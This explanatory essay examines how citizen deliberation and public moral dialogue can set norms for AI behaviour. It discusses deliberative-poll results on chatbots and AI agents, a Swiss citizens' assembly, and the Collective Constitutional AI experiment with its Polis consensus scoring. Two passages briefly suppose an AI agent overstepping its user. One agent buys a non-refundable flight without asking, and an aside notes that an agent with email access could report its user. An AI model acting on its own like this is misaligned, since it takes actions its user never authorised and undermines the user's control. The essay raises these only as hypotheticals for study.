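# Citizen deliberation and society-wide moral dialogue as ways of setting norms for AI behaviour

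## The two processes, and what counts as a change in public values

Citizen deliberation and moral dialogue are two ways a society can work out how its AI systems should behave. In citizen deliberation, organisers select a group of people, usually by lottery, give them information and time to argue, and ask for their considered judgement. In moral dialogue, people talk about right and wrong at home, at work and in the media, without anyone organising the discussion. Over some years, many of them may come to share a view that few held before.

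The difference is easiest to see on a single question, such as whether an AI agent should ask its user before it pays for a flight. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks for its user.

A deliberative procedure would put this question to a mini-public, a group that resembles the wider population and deliberates on its behalf. In a similar exercise in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in an online forum backed by six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. The forum was a deliberative poll, in which members of a mini-public answer the same questionnaire before and after they deliberate. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to the riskier uses if the agent needed approval before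 finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* likewise lists "requiring final approval" among the controls that made people more willing to let agents act. This mini-public would therefore probably want an agent to ask before buying an expensive plane ticket. A citizens' assembly, which meets over several days, would go on to write the rule. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, considers this joint writing much harder and criticises deliberative polls for only recording what citizens think.

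Moral dialogue, as the sociologist Amitai Etzioni named it, happens without anyone convening it. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong week, and its owner complains about it at lunch. Colleagues have similar stories. A newspaper collects them, a consumer group takes up the cause, a court decides who has to pay, and each of these starts more conversations. Eventually people might regard an agent that buys without asking much as they now regard a guest who lights a cigarette without asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the change over smoking as an example of how abruptly settled behaviour can shift. In *Moral Dialogues*, Etzioni holds that the process can produce "shared moral understandings", and he uses the word "megalogue" for many such conversations linked by organisations and media. The Immanent Frame's *Moral megalogues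 over consumerism* (2009) describes a megalogue as involving millions of people and having no clear beginning or end.

### Norms, values and beliefs about other people

An AI behaviour norm is a shared expectation about what an AI system should or should not do. It may be written in a company's rulebook or not written down at all.

Public values are what a population holds to be right or important. They differ from opinions on particular policies and from beliefs about facts. For example, a woman may hold the value that people should control their own money. She may also have the policy opinion that a confirmation screen should appear before every purchase, and believe that her bank refunds mistaken payments. If she learns that the bank doesn't refund them, she may support the confirmation screen more strongly, even though her value hasn't changed.

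Much of the opinion change in deliberative polls may come from participants working out what their existing values imply. James Fishkin, who devised the method, and Robert Luskin report two findings that suggest this in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005). Participants who know the most after deliberation account for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion, and people's values and factual premises predict their policy attitudes better after deliberation than before. However, the second finding would also appear if people adjusted their values to fit their policy attitudes.

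Some survey questions measure values more directly than others. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that in a 2009 poll across the European Union, the share who wanted every possible effort against climate change, even at the economy's expense, rose from 49 to 61 percent. Participants had to rank one good above another to answer that question. In South Korea in 2011, support for expanding one industrial complex rose from 46 to 78 percent. That change is much larger, but new information alone could explain it.

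A social norm is a different thing again, because it depends on what people believe about each other. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the most widely used definition. On her account a person prefers to follow a social norm on condition that she holds two beliefs:

- enough people in her group follow it in situations of this type (an empirical expectation);
- enough of them expect her to follow it too, and may punish her if she does not (a normative expectation).

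What counts as "enough" varies from person to person. If either belief goes, so does her reason to conform.

An agent that asks before paying does so because its makers built it to, so the social norm here governs the makers. Suppose two rival firms each win customers by dropping the confirmation step, though both would be better off if neither dropped it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without a norm both firms drop the step. Bicchieri argues that a norm turns such a situation into a coordination game. A firm then does best by keeping the step if it expects its rival to keep it and expects disapproval for dropping it. But the norm doesn't guarantee this outcome, because if each firm expects the other to drop the step, both still will.

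A perceived norm is what a person believes others do or approve of, and that belief can be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic ignorance. Publishing the true figure could have quickly changed the perceived norm without changing any landlord's own opinion.

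Philosophers disagree about how much private conviction a norm needs. The Encyclopedia contrasts Bicchieri's account with a rival one by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who say that a norm exists in a group only if a significant proportion of its members hold the corresponding attitude and a significant proportion know that they do. Their account implies that a norm disappears when the attitudes do, whereas under Bicchieri's it can persist as long as people believe that everyone else still cares. Her account is more useful for measurement because it gives researchers a reason to ask people about both their own views and their neighbours' views, and to expect the answers to differ.

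### Four results that are easy to confuse

When someone claims that a process "changed values", the claim may refer to any of these:

- A participant's opinion changes. She arrives thinking confirmation screens a nuisance and leaves in favour of them.
- The wider public's values change. People who never heard of the forum come to care more about keeping control over what software does in their name.
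- Perceived norms change. People come to believe that most others disapprove of agents that buy unasked, whatever they think themselves.
- Behaviour or law changes. Users switch confirmation on, developers make it the default, or a legislature requires it.

Any of them can happen without the others. Across eight deliberative polls on electricity supply in Texas, for example, the average share of participants willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from about 50 to 84 percent, according to McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking*. The article credits these results as the basis for policy changes that took Texas from last among the states in wind power in 1996 to first in 2007, though a boom of that size surely had other causes. Participants' opinions and state policy both changed, but neither figure measures the values of Texans who did not take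 part, or what they thought their neighbours wanted.

The link between values and behaviour is also loose. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, but that people treated Chinese people quite tolerantly in practice. Warner and DeFleur's 1969 study of discrimination found that a person's belief about what society says one should do mattered most, more than the person's own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the evidence on attitudes and action mixed, and suggests that often only beliefs about other people's expectations affect what people do. If that is right, a campaign could change people's views about AI agents and still change very little behaviour, because everyone would still assume that everyone else preferred speed.

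### What deliberation was meant to do

Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think if it were better informed, not to change the public's views. He objected that ordinary polls record opinion "as it is", mostly from people who had never thought about the question before the interviewer called. Fishkin and Luskin define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion that is informed, balanced, civil, focused on the merits and open to every view with a significant following. They point out that this definition excludes much everyday conversation, which is the material of moral dialogue. The design also relies on random selection, which gives each citizen an equal chance of taking part. The poll succeeds if its estimate is accurate, even if nobody outside hears about it.

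Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher on whom much deliberative theory draws, asked what makes a decision legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his discourse principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* describes two views of politics that he opposed. Under what he called decisionism, values are brute preferences, and leaders can only choose between them or add them up. Under technocracy, experts find the best means to goals such as growth or security, and nobody debates the goals. Neither view gives public argument a role. Habermas thought that such argument could change what people want, and that the legitimacy of laws depends on public argument.

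A rule for AI agents might affect far more people than the few hundred who deliberate on it. Habermas allows participants to argue on behalf of the absent, since a real discussion among all affected is impossible. Critics answer that this leaves little difference between a real dialogue and one conscientious person thinking the matter through alone. Habermas also never meant formal bodies to do all the deliberating. In his theory, an informal public sphere, an open network of many kinds of discussion, surrounds parliament and the courts. That network looks much like the place where moral dialogue happens.

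A deliberative procedure can therefore be worthwhile even if the wider public's values stay the same. It may have given decision-makers a sound estimate of informed opinion, or given the people a rule affects a fair hearing. But organisers sometimes claim wider effects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also describes deliberative polling as "a form of public education in the broadest sense", and anyone who makes that claim has to show effects on people who did not take part.

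Legitimacy is a problem for AI because developers now write most of the rules that their own models follow. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that the public could refuse to accept the authority of the company that set a system's aims even if the system behaved very well. He treats legitimacy as the belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. This complicates the defence of mini-publics a little, because on this view a forum that nobody has heard of cannot provide legitimacy, however well it deliberated. The public must know that the forum took place and think it a proper way to decide, but need not adopt its conclusions.

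### What would show that values changed

To show that a process changed people's values, a study needs a baseline, the same question wording each time, a comparison group and a later follow-up.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, asked more than a thousand people how AI should behave in high-stakes settings such as handling money. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten prefer systems that ask before acting, even if that makes them slower. This is a useful baseline, but a single survey can't show whether people wanted anything different a year earlier. A difference between these results and those of the November 2025 forum wouldn't show a change in values either, because the two exercises put different questions to different people.

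In Fishkin and Luskin's design, the baseline interview comes before the invitation, because people who know they will attend start reading the news and arguing with their families weeks before the event. A baseline questionnaire on the first morning would miss the effect of this preparation.

A comparison group deals with the rest of the world. If a scandal about runaway purchases breaks during the study, everyone's views may shift, participants' included. The usual remedy is to survey a similar group that does not deliberate and subtract its change from that of the participants. With $T$ for the participants' average, $C$ for the comparison group's, and 1 and 2 for before and after, the estimated effect is

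$$(T_2 - T_1) - (C_2 - C_1).$$

Suppose support for mandatory confirmation rises from 60 to 75 percent among participants and from 60 to 68 percent in the comparison group. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an effect of 7 points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of participants alone would give 15. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount without the forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) used it for a forum with Meta on the principles that should guide AI chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* also reports control groups, for an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law.

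Not every study has a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three Stanford events, one of which had no control group, so its participants cannot be compared with people who did not deliberate. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) relies only on questions asked before and after the process. The share of participants who thought the public had useful insights for guiding AI assistants rose every time, which the paper calls "basic evidence" of change. However, participants might have given more favourable answers because they had just spent time supplying such insights themselves.

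*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows how misleading a before-and-after figure can be. The experiment compared AI-guided reflection before a group discussion with a static alternative and a control condition. Participants with the AI guide shifted by an average of 0.73 points from start to finish, but the static group shifted by 0.76 and the control group by 0.79. The guide did prompt more reconsideration during the reflection phase, but by the end of the discussion the total movement was about the same in all three groups. This is evidence against a lasting effect of the reflection exercise on the amount of movement. It does not show what effect the discussion had, because the control group also took part in it, and testing that would require a comparison group that did not discuss.

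Those figures also measure how far individuals moved in either direction. Fishkin and Luskin warn that some such movement is only the "random bouncing-around" of half-formed attitudes. Net change is better evidence, and it was smaller in the 2026 experiment. Opinion shifted about a third of a point towards opposing facial recognition technology, a similar amount on work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for Americans on low incomes), and hardly at all on public broadcasting.

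The standard deliberative poll does not include a later follow-up. Participants fill in the second questionnaire at the end of the weekend, while the arguments are fresh and the other members of their group are still around them. An opinion that fades within a month may still be good evidence of what informed people think, but it is poor evidence that their values changed. A claim about the wider public's values needs a follow-up survey of people who did not take part.

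Moral dialogue is harder to test than citizen deliberation. Nobody knows in advance when it will start, so there is a baseline only if a survey happened to ask the right question years earlier. Because everyone follows the same news, there is also no obvious comparison group. Researchers have to look for places that a court ruling did not cover, or people whom a campaign reached late. If they find none, they can use a long run of surveys to show that values changed, but they cannot identify the cause.

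## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI: what happens in the room

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States joined video calls to discuss how AI chatbots should treat their users. Meta ran the event with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and wrote 20 proposals on AI.

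The chatbot forum was a deliberative poll and the Swiss event was a citizens' assembly. The two methods are much alike until the end, when a deliberative poll gives participants a final questionnaire and a citizens' assembly drafts proposals. In both, organisers choose participants who together resemble the population, brief them on the arguments, divide them into small groups and bring in experts to answer questions.

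### Who accepts the invitation

The Swiss organisers began with 7,000 randomly chosen addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered the questionnaire that came with the invitation, and 177 of them were willing and free to attend all four days.

The organisers then held a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the final 40 would come as close as possible to all the targets. If someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement the same way.

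The lottery corrected some of the skew among the volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44 percent of those who answered the questionnaire and 49 percent of the volunteers, but 37.5 percent of the assembly. People who placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale made up 11 percent of respondents and 7 percent of volunteers, and the lottery raised their share only to 8 percent, or three people.

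A lottery can only balance the traits that organisers record and use. The EPFL AI Center suspects the technical topic put off some people who felt they didn't know enough about AI to answer. The questionnaire asked about familiarity with AI, but the report does not list it among the targets for the draw. The 40 participants could therefore match the region on age and education and still be unusually interested in AI.

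The chatbot forum drew on a different pool, the polling firm YouGov's online panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people, and 5,476 expressed interest in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. About 39 percent of those invited took part.

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the results apply to the general population of each country, because the samples were representative and YouGov weighted the answers. That seems too strong. Weighting, like the Swiss lottery, can match a sample to the population in age and still leave it atypical in its curiosity about chatbots.

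The control group helps more. Its members had also said they were interested, so both groups were made up of people who liked the idea of a forum. But the match isn't perfect, because participants had to give up a weekend, whereas controls only had to fill in a second survey, which 74 percent of them did. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated.

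### Who writes the questions

Participants in a deliberative poll receive a briefing that sets out each proposal with arguments for and against. For the chatbot forum, an advisory committee checked this material and supplied many of the experts who answered questions. For the November 2025 forum on AI agents, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights non-profit) and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of the reviewers also served as experts.

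Reviewers like these can remove a one-sided argument, but only after somebody has chosen the subject. According to Meta, the guiding questions of the AI agents forum were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that people will use agents. Someone who thinks that no company should sell software able to spend a customer's money can vote against particular proposals but would have trouble getting that view onto the agenda.

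This is hard to fix because the method measures change by asking the same questions before and after deliberation, so organisers have to write them in advance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, explains that participants receive "options with associated tradeoffs". If a participant thinks of a better option halfway through the weekend, she can argue for it in her group, but the second questionnaire won't include it.

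Who pays for a forum also matters. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* documents that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. A company that commissions a forum about its own products has more reason to ask how to build them than whether to build them at all.

A citizens' assembly can leave the agenda more open. The Swiss participants chose their own priority issues, and some of their proposals would be unusual on a list written by a company. They called for labels for work made by humans, measures to promote human contact in an "all-AI" world, and continued freedom for everyone not to use AI.

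But assemblies have hosts too. EPFL, which hosted this one, is a research university, and one of the assembly's 20 proposals asks for long-term research funding. The participants may have proposed this because they trusted universities. In the preliminary survey, 57 percent of people trusted universities and 10 percent trusted technology companies. There is no sign that the organisers steered the participants, but the proposal would be more convincing if an assembly with a different host had made it.

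The most detailed criticism of framing comes from a smaller exercise in Brussels. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) studied a citizen jury, which works much like a citizens' assembly. About 20 residents considered an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a brownout, a partial power failure. An outside organisation recruited the jurors and ran the sessions, but it chose the question, scenario and expert witnesses together with the researchers. The jurors ranked household types and values, and wrote conditions for the system.

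Pop Stefanija and Heyman used 24 hours of transcripts, observers' notes, and surveys from before and after the jury to examine what its design made easy or difficult. They found that the jury included the knowledge of people whom AI ethics normally leaves out. But it also narrowed "problem-posing", the jurors' chance to say what the problem was, and discouraged ways of knowing that did not fit the format. The results risked sounding like the generic ethical principles that the jury was supposed to improve on.

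The jury's task was to find principles and red lines for an AI system. A juror who said that the city should spend its money on preventing brownouts, or that elected officials should decide who loses power, would therefore have seemed to be changing the subject.

This was one jury with an invented technology, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman helped to design it. It cannot show how often juries narrow a problem, or by how much. But organisers also chose the topic of every other forum described here before the participants arrived, so the risk is not limited to Brussels.

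### The discussion

In the chatbot forum, software called the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform moderated the discussions. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, stepped in when someone was uncivil and moved each group through the proposals. Near the end of a session, it helped the group agree on questions for the experts. The groups then joined a plenary session, where a panel of experts with competing views answered the questions.

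Software of this kind treats every group alike and has no opinions to reveal to participants, as a human moderator might through facial expressions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that moderated discussion appears to reduce polarisation among people with diverse views, but it notes that the supporting results come from face-to-face events. These results may not carry over fully to video calls.

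The Swiss assembly met in person. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in democratic lotteries and deliberation, designed the programme. On the first day, participants talked in small groups about why they had come and how they already used AI. They then agreed on their own rules for listening, sharing speaking time and keeping discussions confidential. They spent the remaining time choosing issues and drafting proposals, without using AI.

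An assembly's text can show what the group agreed on, and sometimes why, but not how much anyone's views changed. The 734 answers to the Swiss survey describe opinion before the assembly, mostly among people who did not attend it, so comparing them with the 20 proposals would not show whether participants changed their minds.

### One proposal, before and after

Participants in the chatbot forum rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer the best experience, even if the user is not informed.

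American participants gave this an average of 5.11 before deliberating and 4.15 afterwards. The American controls gave it 5.14 and then 4.77. The effect of the forum, as a difference in differences, is

$$(4.15 - 5.11) - (4.77 - 5.14) = -0.96 - (-0.37) = -0.59.$$

Chang and colleagues report −0.595, calculated from figures with more decimal places. The control group, which held no discussions, moved in the same direction by well over a third as much as the participants. The controls may have seen something in the news, or the first questionnaire may have set them thinking. The difference between the groups is still statistically significant. Among participants, opposition to the proposal rose from 36 to 52 percent.

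In Germany the participants moved almost as far, by −0.91, but the controls moved by −0.45, and the difference of −0.46 is not statistically significant. In Brazil the controls hardly moved, so the effect there was −1.15, the largest in the forum.

The forum had no clear effect on most proposals. Of 144 comparisons with controls (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. If the forum had had no effect, chance would have produced about 7 significant results, or about 2 per country. The Spanish results are therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the American total is not far above what chance would produce.

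Chang and colleagues point out that opinions that didn't change are also informative, since participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a fair defence of the deliberative poll as an estimate of informed opinion, but it doesn't support the claim that deliberation changes minds.

A few of the significant effects also look weaker on closer inspection. The largest in Germany, at 1.01, was for the proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations. Participants started at 5.32 and rose by about half a point, while controls started at 6.02 and fell by about half a point. When two groups differ at the start partly by chance, their averages tend to move closer together at the next measurement, even without any intervention. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain some of the German result.

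An American result has the same problem. Among participants, support for using past conversations when the user is informed and can delete the history rose from 6.98 to 7.50. The control group stayed at about 7.5 throughout, so participants ended up about where the controls had started. The American result for uninformed users is more reliable because both groups started at almost the same rating and then diverged.

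Sample size limits what a forum can detect. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build and use such systems. The national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls.

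Suppose that the poll used a 0 to 10 scale, and that individual ratings changed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the national difference in differences would be

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{202} + \tfrac{1}{273}} \approx 0.28,$$

so an effect would have to reach about 0.55 points to be statistically significant. For Colorado the threshold would be about 1.1 points. Only one of the 144 comparisons in the chatbot forum was that large. On these assumptions, the national sample could detect a moderate change of opinion, but the Colorado sample would miss nearly everything of the size that the chatbot forum found.

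### Facts, opinions and values

Some of the changes in the chatbot forum were clearly gains in knowledge. Participants answered five factual questions before and after the forum, and the briefing contained all the answers. The biggest gain in every country was on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or present false statements as true. The share who answered correctly rose by 7 points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points in the other countries. The share of American participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, from 57 to 69 percent.

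Other changes came from people forming an opinion for the first time. In Germany, agreement that chatbots meant for information should give predictable answers rose from 63 to 75 percent. Disagreement barely changed, but "don't know" fell from 14 to 3 percent, so most of the gain probably came from people who had previously had no view.

Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 percent in the United States and from 66 to 75 percent in Spain. Since Meta sponsored the event, a sceptic might suspect that the briefing caused the change. Another possible cause is that some people tried a chatbot after hearing about the forum and liked it. The share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60 to 71 percent between the two surveys. Chang and colleagues compare participants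 with controls on the policy proposals but not on this question, so the figures can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of trying a chatbot.

Changes in values are harder to find. In Spain, the share of participants who wanted a chatbot to remind people with every answer that it is a bot fell from 22 to 6 percent, and in the United States it fell from 34 to 19 percent. But support for occasional reminders, or for reminders when a user signs up, rose in both countries, and after deliberating no more than 5 percent in any country thought it unnecessary to tell people at all. Participants still believed that users should know, but had decided that constant reminders were a poor way to tell them.

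That belief didn't depend on deliberation, either. In the Swiss survey, 90 percent agreed that AI systems should always make clear when a user is dealing with a machine.

### Acceptance with conditions attached

The chatbot forum asked three versions of a question about past conversations, each with stronger protection for the user than the last. This table gives the difference in differences for each version, in points on the 0 to 10 scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

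| Chatbots should use past conversations... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| if the user is informed | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
| if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |

In Brazil, Spain and the United States, deliberation lowered support for the version with no protection and raised it for the version with the most protection. This is the clearest pattern in the forum, even allowing for the doubt about the last American figure. Participants became more particular about the terms on which their data could be used, rather than more or less willing to have it used at all.

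The gap existed before the forum, though, when 44 percent of American participants favoured the unprotected version and 67 percent favoured the version with deletion. Afterwards the figures were 34 and 78 percent. Participants may have come to care more about consent, or they may have always cared about it and the weekend of discussion helped them see what it required. The ratings fit both explanations because none of the three proposals made anyone give something up for consent. Asking participants to choose between consent and a noticeably better service would have been more revealing.

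The wording may also have contributed. Anyone who reads "even if the user is not informed" shortly before "if the user is informed" can see that the organisers are interested in whether users are informed. The controls read the same words, so the wording alone can't explain the differences in the table. But it may have directed the group discussions towards consent and away from other concerns, such as whether a chatbot should store conversations at all.

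Many participants apparently objected to romantic relationships with chatbots even when the user gave informed consent. After deliberating, only about 37 percent in each country agreed that informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, while at least 72 percent wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship. This objection is closer to a value than most of the other answers are, and it changed little. Support for the companionship limit changed significantly relative to the controls only in Germany, where it weakened slightly.

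### What people want from AI agents

Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI agents, in October 2024. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 controls. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants had a similar concern with consent and preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what they were doing.

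The same concern therefore turned up in nine countries with very different politics and levels of wealth, which makes it unlikely to be a quirk of one sample. However, the same partners ran both forums, so any habit in how they write proposals would also turn up in all nine.

Participants' beliefs about AI sometimes moved in opposite directions from one forum to another. CDDRL reports that support for the statement that people will feel less lonely with AI fell in the 2024 forum. In Spain in 2023, agreement with almost the same statement had risen from 44 to 54 percent.

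At the Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025, participants were more willing to accept agents in medicine and finance if the user had to approve the final action. An approval step changes the proposal, so this need not mean that participants changed their minds about risky agents. Someone can reject an agent that pays bills without asking and accept one that waits for approval, without any change in values.

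Most respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, who had not deliberated, also preferred agents that ask first. Among those who used AI daily at work, 94 percent wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. The forum may therefore have confirmed a condition that most people would have named without deliberating. The summaries from Stanford and Meta don't include before-and-after figures, so we can't tell how many participants changed their minds.

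Less predictably, the forum's participants in both India and the United States preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture over standardised ones. But according to Meta, they wanted the agent to ask users about their culture rather than guess it from location or language. An agent that adjusted its manners because a user was in Chennai would go against this preference, even if it guessed right.

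Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced another Industry-Wide Forum, with more companies, for later in 2026. It would be especially useful if the organisers asked participants about the same agent with and without an approval step, and published their answers from before and after deliberation alongside those of a control group.

The Swiss assembly considered similar technology without a company's list of questions and reached less accommodating conclusions. Its members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously. The agents forum, which began by asking how people should use agents, produced conditions for using them. The difference may come from the framing, but it may equally come from the people, since the two events drew on different countries and used different methods. Organisers could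 test this by dividing one sample at random, giving half a prepared list of proposals and letting the other half write its own.

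## Writing a constitution for an AI system from public input

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot in their own words. The proposals with the broadest support formed a collective constitution, a set of written principles for an AI system drawn from public input. The two organisations then trained a language model on it. As far as they knew, nobody had trained a language model on such a document before.

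They used Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had already applied to its Claude models. The developer writes a list of principles in plain English. The model revises its own draft answers to fit those principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. An AI system then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer uses these choices as the reward in further training.

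The usual alternative to a constitution is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which leaves the raters' values unstated. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) prefer a constitution because people can read, cite and dispute it.

### Collecting the statements

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter attracted more spam. The constitution therefore reflects the views of Americans who were already paying some attention to AI in 2023.

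Participants used Polis, an open-source web application in which people vote on each other's short statements. They saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements and based seven of them on Anthropic's own constitution.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. A typical participant therefore did not vote on most of the remaining statements.

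Some of the moderators' decisions were debatable. For example, they removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give a chatbot the ability to report anything. That was reasonable in 2023. Today, an AI agent with access to email could report its user, and whether it should is a serious moral question.

### How Polis scores agreement

Polis first groups participants who vote alike. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone has not voted on a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average vote on it. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which participants differ most, and places everyone on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm divides the participants into two to five opinion groups, using whichever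 number separates them most clearly. The 1,002 Americans fell into two groups.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define a "group-aware consensus" score for each statement. If $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement and $N_g$ is the number who voted on it, the score is

$$\prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g}{2 + N_g}.$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 set this estimate to one half before anyone has voted and keep the first few votes from counting too much. For example, if three people vote and all agree, the estimate is 0.8 rather than 1.

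Suppose that one group has 100 members and another has 50, and that everyone votes on two statements about AI agents. "An agent should ask before it pays" wins 80 agreements in the large group and 30 in the small one. Its score is

$$\frac{81}{102} \times \frac{31}{52} \approx 0.47.$$

"An agent should always buy the cheapest option" wins 95 agreements in the large group but only 10 in the small one, and its score is

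$$\frac{96}{102} \times \frac{11}{52} \approx 0.20.$$

The raw totals are close, at 110 and 105 agreements out of 150, so a simple majority vote would pass both statements. But most of the small group rejected the second one, and multiplying the fractions lets that group lower its score almost single-handedly. *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes this as protection against the "tyranny of the majority".

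The protection depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose the clustering algorithm had instead put the same 150 people into two groups of 75, with 52 people in one and 53 in the other agreeing to buy the cheapest option. The score would then be

$$\frac{53}{77} \times \frac{54}{77} \approx 0.48,$$

although nobody had changed a vote. The number of groups also matters. If 80 percent of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.64 with two groups but only about 0.33 with five. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

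The score also does not measure how strongly people feel. A participant who thinks a rule would save lives and one who mildly likes it each add one agreement. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so someone who is unsure lowers the score as much as someone who objects. Small and colleagues say Polis is poorly suited to ranking priorities, and they have considered letting participants mark statements as important to them.

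### From statements to principles

In the 2023 experiment, the median statement scored 0.70. The score may be this high because Americans largely agreed about chatbots, or because many of the statements were hard to disagree with.

Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then added public statements to the new one, highest-scoring first, until it also had 95. This set the cut-off score at 0.723, which a statement could reach if about 85 percent of each group agreed with it. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that they could compare the trained models fairly, but this meant that the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how much of the public's input the new one included.

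Three researchers then merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final document had 75 principles.

Merging similar statements stopped an idea from gaining weight because many people had submitted it, but it also discarded a possible sign of what people cared about. Ten statements about bias and objectivity, for example, became four principles. Anthropic's constitution did not limit repetition in this way and used the word "harmless" six times.

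The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and the needs of people with disabilities. It also focused more on what a model should do, while Anthropic's concentrated on what a model should avoid. Some of Anthropic's principles had no close public equivalent, including one against giving medical advice and one favouring answers suitable for children.

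The cut-off kept out some eccentric proposals, such as making the AI an ordained minister. It also excluded two statements that expressed a real conflict of values. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups did not agree on either. The organisers had written both as part of the original 21, to make sure participants saw some controversial statements.

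The constitution includes a principle about encouraging "the common good between humans", which few people would reject, but it doesn't specify what a model should do when the common good requires someone to give something up. Selecting statements for agreement tends to leave such conflicts unresolved, because statements that put one value ahead of another are the most likely to divide people.

### What the trained model did

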